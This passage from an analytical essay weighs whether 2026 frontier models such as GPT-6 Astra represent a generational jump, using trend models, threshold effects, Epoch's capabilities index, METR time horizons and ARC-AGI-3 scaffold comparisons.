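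The scaffold doesn't seem to explain the faults. The team repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex, and most of them appeared again. Sol did find a dataset with real changes, which Opus had mostly failed to do, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days. The result therefore holds for two strong models from mid-2026. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, and newer models have appeared since.

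### What the sceptics can still say

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for decades that neural networks work well on problems similar to their training data but become unreliable on less similar ones. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argues that learning to predict text doesn't give a system a model of the world good enough to predict the results of its actions. He also thinks that producing an answer one token at a time lets errors build up.

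Sceptics can accept all the progress since 2024 and still doubt that it carries over to unfamiliar problems. When a test becomes famous, developers can train on problems like it, so a rising score may only mean that the training data now cover more ground. The fairest test is therefore a model's first encounter with a new kind of problem, and models have done poorly there. They scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in spring and got nothing out of 30 games of Earthborne Rangers. Later models made big gains, but by then both tests were public. Epoch AI read its July result as a sign that models were still fairly limited by their training distributions, and thought that focused training could probably raise the scores. People don't need that kind of retraining to learn a new board game.

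This argument is stronger than a list of silly mistakes, because fixing the mistakes doesn't answer it. But if sceptics take every success as proof that the problem was close to the training data, no success could count against their theory. They would need to say in advance which problems are far from that data. Opus 5.5's gain from practice is awkward for them, since its parameters didn't change between the first game and the last. The success on hidden games is awkward for them too, even if Astra had trained on other games in the same style.

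Open problems in mathematics look like the best counterexample, because a solution that nobody has found can't be in the training data. OpenAI claims in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model had "already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics". If that is right, a language model can do more than recombine published answers to the same question.

The value of the claim depends on the proofs. A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean and have a program check every step, though people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Otherwise, specialists have to read the argument, which may take months. OpenAI's sentence doesn't identify the problems or anyone who checked the solutions, and "helped" could mean anything from making a useful suggestion to writing the whole proof. On that evidence, readers can't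 treat any of these proofs as independently checked. In the same announcement, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. A program can check those answers, but the problems test whether a model can reach a definite result, not whether it can prove something new.

Even a fully checked proof would refute only the sceptics' claim that models can't go beyond what people have already written. It wouldn't show that a model can learn an unfamiliar domain, because developers have trained models hardest on mathematics, and a model can make thousands of attempts at a proof and keep the one that works. The agents that failed at NeurIPS research had no comparable way to check which of their early ideas were worth another week of work.

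## How to tell a generational jump from steady progress

Leading models improve every few months, so a record score alone isn't evidence of a generational jump. The gain has to be larger than the usual pace would have produced in the same time, and it has to appear across many kinds of task under unchanged testing conditions. This is hard to establish because steady improvement can look like a leap on an unsuitable test, and random variation in scores can hide a real leap on a broad test.

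### Jumps, slopes and thresholds

Suppose ability y has been growing by b points a year until something changes at time t₀. A simple description of what follows is

$$y(t) = a + bt + J\,[t \ge t_0] + c\,\max(0,\; t - t_0)$$

The bracket is 0 before the change and 1 from then on. J is a one-time, lasting jump in level, while c is a change of slope. If b is 6 points a year, a jump of 5 points puts the field permanently ten months ahead of schedule. If progress instead speeds up to 14 points a year, the gain over the old trend is zero at first, 8 points after a year and 16 after two. One new model may be enough to detect a big jump, but detecting a change of slope takes a series of models.

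Ability can also grow smoothly while the test gives credit only for a finished job. If a task has 50 steps that must all succeed, compounding errors produce these results:

| Accuracy per step | Errors per 100 steps | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 5 | 8% |
| 99% | 1 | 61% |

Accuracy per step rises by five points and then by four, but success on the task rises by about 7 points and then by 53. Part of that last jump is real, since cutting errors from 5 in 100 to 1 is a bigger improvement than cutting them from 10 to 5. But if each new model only halves the error rate of the one before, from 10% to 5%, 2.5% and 1.25%, success on the task rises from 0.5% to 8%, 28% and 53%. Someone who saw only those scores might dismiss the first model and call the third a breakthrough, even though the error rate fell by the same factor each time.

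*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) describes sudden gains of this sort. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On some arithmetic tests, models scored close to zero until they reached a certain size, then improved steeply.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these leaps came from the scoring. A sum counts as correct only if every digit is right, so it is a small version of the 50-step task. When they counted how many tokens of each answer were wrong, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with size. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

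The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Wei's group had already warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual gains, and Schaeffer's didn't claim that abilities never emerge. Finding a smooth measure afterwards doesn't mean that anyone could have forecast the leap, because a forecaster has to know in advance which measure to follow and at what value whole tasks start to succeed. The leap can also matter a lot to users. Someone who needs all 50 steps done has no use for a model that gets each step right 90% of the time, but one that does so 99% of the time is quite useful. We can't tell from the leap whether the developer found a new method or just kept improving the old one.

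### Two long-running measures

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) reduces the threshold problem by combining many benchmarks. It uses the same idea from exam design, item response theory, as the study of simulated laboratories. If a model has ability θ, and benchmark j has difficulty b and steepness a, the expected score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta - b_j)}}$$

Epoch estimates every model's ability and every test's difficulty and steepness together, choosing the values that best reproduce the known scores. Two models evaluated on different tests can still be compared through other models evaluated on both tests. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

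On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.2, models at 120, 130, 140, 150 and 160 on the index would score 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. The scores appear to jump and then level off, even though the index rises by ten points each time.

The ECI doesn't adjust for how much computing a model uses per answer. OpenAI's Pro versions, which use more, account for five of the 13 record-setting reasoning models in Epoch AI's September 2026 data. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 and ordinary GPT-5.5 scored 158.7. That three-point gap equals about two and a half months of progress at the recent pace. The index also can't resolve small differences. Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by two points in an earlier edition but trails it slightly in the newer one.

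METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. If t is the time a person needs, the curve has the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{s}}$$

where s sets how quickly success falls with length, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time. With a horizon of an hour and s at 1, the model completes a third of two-hour tasks and 80% of 15-minute ones.

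The threshold problem arises when the task is fixed and the success rate leaps. METR's time horizon instead fixes the success rate and measures how long a task a model can complete at that rate. In the example of halving errors, the number of steps that a model completes half the time goes from 6.6 to 13.5 to 27.4, close to a steady doubling. Researchers therefore plot horizons on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling makes a straight line. In its January 2026 update, METR put the doubling time at around seven months over its whole record and at three or four months among recent models.

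### What to check

The table sets out six checks on a claimed jump.

| Check | If progress is steady | If there was a jump | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same scaffold for old and new model | The gain shrinks towards the trend | The gain stays well above it | A scaffold that suits only one model's training |
| Equal inference cost | Extra computing explains much of the gain | Most of the gain remains | Price cuts, and reasoning that outsiders can't see |
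| Breadth over unrelated held-out tests | A few tests leap and the rest follow their trends | Most tests beat their trends | Tests that share a skill, or that leave no room to improve |
| pass@k at large k | The old model catches up | The new model stays ahead | Lucky guesses, and too few attempts |
| Unseen tasks | The gain is smaller on tests published after the model | The gain holds | New questions in a familiar style |
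| Equivalent training compute | A modest increase would have bought the same gain | It would have taken about as much extra as a new flagship gets | Estimates that reach beyond the measured range |

pass@k tests for something slightly different from the others, because a model can become far more reliable, and far more useful on long tasks, without solving anything new. A lead that survives at large k is harder to put down to elicitation.

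Benchmark designers usually keep questions secret to help ensure that models haven't seen them. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), for example, explains that the organisers of the ARC-AGI puzzles report top scores only on hidden sets.

The last check comes from Davidson and colleagues, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They propose a common currency, the compute-equivalent gain. Let f(C) be the score that a plain model reaches with training compute C. If some improvement raises a model trained with C₀ to a score of s, then

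$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{f^{-1}(s)}{C_0}$$

Suppose ten times the training compute adds ten points to a benchmark, and a better prompt adds seven. The prompt helps as much as multiplying training compute by 10^0.7, or about 5. If each new flagship gets 100 times the compute of the last, that is about a third of a generation on a log scale. Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning methods they surveyed helped as much as multiplying training compute by more than 5, and some by more than 20. They based these estimates on published scores rather than new experiments, so the numbers are rough, and each applies only to the benchmark it came from.

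### The acceleration of 2024

Progress sped up around the time OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score grew 90% faster after April 2024 than before, and that METR's time horizons grew about 40% faster after October. A later Epoch AI analysis divided models by type instead of date. The top score rose 14 points a year among reasoning models and 6 among the others.

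Epoch's two trend lines let us separate the jump from the change of slope. On 12 September 2024, when o1-mini came out, the reasoning line stood at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at 132.6. That 4.7-point jump equals about nine months of progress at the old pace. By June 2026 the reasoning line had reached 162.0, while the non-reasoning line would have been at 143.7 if it had continued. The original jump accounts for about a quarter of this 18-point gap, and the steeper slope accounts for the rest.

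Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests the same idea more strictly. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checked how well each predicted the next six months. The curves included a straight line, several that gradually steepen, and one that reaches infinity on a finite date. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted best overall across the ECI, METR's horizons and an index of mathematics tests. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. But on any one of these measures, several of the steepening curves predicted about as well. The records are therefore strong evidence that progress got faster, but much weaker evidence that it did so in one jump.

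A fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its results best. It is a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions, but also notes that with only about a year of earlier results, an acceleration could have gone undetected. If the first explanation is right, the acceleration partly fails the breadth check, because the three measures that sped up rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers.

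#### What caused it

The dates don't fully support crediting reasoning training with the whole change. The ECI's break falls in April 2024, five months before o1. The early date could be an artefact of fitting one bent line to a record that contains a jump, because the line has to steepen before the jump to meet the later points. Epoch's two lines, extended backwards, cross in early February 2024, when no reasoning model was on the market.

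But the models Epoch classes as non-reasoning had also sped up. The best of them scored 126.2 in March 2023 (GPT-4), 126.5 nearly a year later (Claude 3 Opus) and 137.6 a year after that (GPT-4.5). Their frontier gained almost nothing in the first year and 11 points in the second, a difference hidden by the average of 6 points a year. GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points either way, so the first year may not have been as flat as it looks. Still, anyone who attributes the whole acceleration to reasoning training has to explain the second year's gain. Epoch's researchers note that developers began to use more computing per answer, more reinforcement learning and long written reasoning within the same few months, so we can't tell from the timing which of them mattered.

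Pairs of models built on the same pretrained network are better evidence, because pretraining can't explain the difference between them. Epoch's data include a few likely pairs.

| Network | ECI, ordinary version | ECI, reasoning version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (reasoning version: R1) | 133.1 | 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 135.2 | 136.2 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, July 2025 | 139.0 | 144.8 | 5.7 |

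The average gain is 4.5 points, close to the 4.7-point jump between the trend lines. With only three pairs, the match may be luck, and the developers may have changed more than the reasoning training. Still, it suggests that post-training alone can produce a jump of about this size. A single jump doesn't explain the steeper slope that followed, which required continued improvement. One possible cause is the growth in reinforcement-learning compute, which OpenAI increased more than tenfold between o1 and o3. If that is the cause, the slope should flatten once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the training budget. The slope hadn't clearly flattened by August 2026.

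Whether R1's 6.6-point gain counts as a generational jump depends on which jump it is compared with. It is close to the 7.0 points by which Claude 3 Opus beat Claude 2, and smaller than the 9.0 points by which Llama 3-70B beat Llama 2-70B. GPT-5 beat GPT-4 by 23.8 points, but those releases were almost two and a half years apart.

We can also make a crude estimate of its compute-equivalent gain. Meta trained the three sizes of Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens each, so their training compute was roughly proportional to their parameters. The largest had 50 times as many parameters as the smallest and scored 13.6 points more. At that rate, 6.6 points would take about seven times the compute. But most of the gain came between the smallest and middle models. Going from 70 to 405 billion parameters added only 3.5 points, and at that rate 6.6 points would take 28 times the compute. Even this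 range is uncertain, because the error margins on the Llama scores are wide and DeepSeek's models may scale differently. By comparison, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining.

DeepSeek got something close to a generation's gain with very little training compute. But that estimate leaves out the compute needed to run the model, and R1 writes far more before it answers. When Shojaee's experiments gave models equal token budgets, the ordinary models caught up on MATH-500 but not on medium-sized puzzles, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain if the models used equal compute to answer.

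### GPT-6 Astra

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 look much more like a jump. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026 and Astra eight weeks later. In the same scaffold, the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. ARC Prize called Astra "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities".

The most widely shared comparison, 99.9% against 7.8%, used scores from different scaffolds. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out and admits that the site's own launch coverage made the same mistake. Of the 92-point difference, 55 points separate the two models in the Standard harness. The other 37 come from moving Astra to the Provider Adapter harness, at a slightly different effort setting. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a harsher criticism, that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt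 optimisation. This seems wrong for ARC-AGI-3, because the Standard harness is the same for every developer and Astra set a record there too.

#### The dated series

The same mix-up could easily distort the record of later models. Under the definitions on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, a result can come from either scaffold, but ARC Prize's *Results*, a list of scores by date, doesn't label which scaffold was used. It lists 99.95% for GPT-6, which can only be the Adapter score.

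| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score | Scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18 | Standard |
| April | GPT-5.5 | 0.43 | Standard |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78 | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16 | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.95 | Provider Adapter |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.44 | Not labelled |
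| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.37 | Not labelled |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46 | Not labelled |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72 | Not labelled |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09 | Not labelled |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00 | Not labelled |

Each of the first five rows either predates ARC Prize's decision to report both scaffolds or carries its own label, so together they form a usable series. The last six rows don't extend that series. If they are Adapter scores, they should be compared with Astra's 99.95%, and they show other developers catching up within about ten weeks rather than further progress at the top.

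The gain also looks less like a single leap because Claude Opus 5, which came between the two OpenAI models, scored 30.16%. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), there was time to test it only at High effort, so its best score may have been higher. Astra scored 54.8% at its own High setting, though the two companies' settings may not be equivalent.

#### How much of the leap is a threshold

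On ARC-AGI-3, a small gain in ability can raise the score a lot, because a player who gets stuck on one level also misses the later levels, which carry more weight. ARC Prize also found that leading models tend to play a level either well or not at all. Once a model understood a game, it usually played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected even successful models to need many more moves. Astra in the Adapter beat the typical human tester on 96% of levels.

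A rough calculation gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose every game has six levels, and a model either solves a level at human speed, with probability q, or gets stuck there for good. It completes level l with probability q^l, and since level l has weight l, the average score is

$$E = \frac{1}{21}\sum_{l=1}^{6} l\,q^{l}$$

Solving for q turns each score into an implied chance of cracking a single level.

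| Model | Score | Implied chance per level |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | 74% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 89% |

By this measure, the step from GPT-5.5 to Sol (39 points in 11 weeks) was nearly as large as the step from Sol to Astra (42 points in eight weeks). On the leaderboard, the first step looks less than a seventh as large as the second. The odds, or ratio of success to failure, also rose roughly tenfold in each step. The assumptions are crude, since real games vary in length and later levels are harder, and a score of 0.43% may come from a few lucky levels. But the series looks more like a very fast climb from spring to autumn than one sudden jump in September.

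That climb may itself be unusual, but ARC-AGI-3 is too new to have an earlier trend for comparison. The scores on the Results page since the start of September are also consistent with a test that has a threshold. Seven of the 15 are at or below about 10%, six are above 96%, and only two lie between. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and differed by about two points on ARC-AGI-2, but on ARC-AGI-3 they scored 2.55% and 72.44%. Different scaffolds might explain part of that gap, but a threshold would also produce a gap like this.

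#### Beyond one benchmark

The broad measure shows a much smaller change. Epoch AI's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra gives it an ECI of 167. Epoch AI's trend line, based on data from before the release, predicted 165.3 for that week, with a 90% range of 162.0 to 170.8. That puts Astra about six weeks ahead of the trend. Astra beat Sol by 5.9 points, while eight weeks of ordinary progress would have added 2.2. But Sol had been two points below the trend line, so comparing the two models exaggerates the change.

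This is weaker evidence against a jump than it may seem, because a jump as large as the one in 2024 would have put Astra's expected score at about 170, and 167 is low but still within the normal scatter around that. One model's score can't settle the question. Later record-setters should stay above the old line by about the same margin if there was a lasting jump, and by a growing margin if the slope increased. That line reaches 168.2 in mid-November.

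Better note-taking alone could also explain why ARC-AGI-3 scores rose so much more than the ECI. In the Standard harness a model depends on its own notes, and ARC Prize was struck by how precise and compact Astra's were. Astra invented a shorthand for each game, recording positions, rules and multi-step plans in a few symbols. Better notes help a model in every game in this harness, but they don't necessarily mean it reasons better elsewhere. Note-taking can't explain the whole difference, though, because notes matter less when a model can keep its reasoning, and Astra still scored far higher under those conditions than Sol had in OpenAI's test, although on different games.

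A test published after Astra's release gives some evidence on unseen tasks. AA-Robotics-Sim, which Artificial Analysis released on 25 November, has language models write code to control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. The models get five practice runs per task and then face altered scenes. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* lists nine models' scores out of 100. Astra scored 46.1, while Claude Fable 5.1, released the same week, scored 29.1. Claude Opus 5.5, released about three weeks later, scored 48.2. These scores are consistent with a real lead that rivals soon closed, but they can't measure the step from Sol to Astra because Sol wasn't among the nine.

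The verdict on a new model can also depend heavily on the choice of benchmark. GPT-6.2 Astra, from 17 November, scored 71.0 on this robotics test, nearly 25 points more than GPT-6 Astra. On two tests of professional work, the same upgrade gained 5.2 and 6.2 points, according to OpenAI figures reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Points aren't equivalent across tests, but GPT-6.2 could look like a new generation to someone who followed only robotics, and would probably look like a routine update to someone who followed only office work. The 5.2-point gain came at less than a third of the earlier model's cost, so it didn't come from more computing per task.

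Scaffolds matter for robots too. In a separate experiment with physical arms, also described by Laurente-Ticong, researchers gave Astra better control software without changing the model. It then stood three bottles upright in all ten attempts, up from five in ten, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4.

Even if Astra was a generational jump, we can't tell from the scores how OpenAI achieved it. GPT-5.6 came in three sizes or tiers, with Sol at the top. GPT-6 has a tier called Astra above its own Sol, so GPT-5.6 Sol may correspond to the tier below Astra. Each step up in tier within GPT-5.6 added 2 to 3 ECI points, so the tier difference could account for a good part of Astra's 5.9-point lead. If Astra is a larger network, some of its gain comes from pretraining and isn't evidence for prompts, scaffolds or reinforcement learning. To credit those methods, we would need two models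 built on the same pretrained network, like the pair DeepSeek's V3 and R1 provide for 2024, but tested in the same scaffold and at the same cost.
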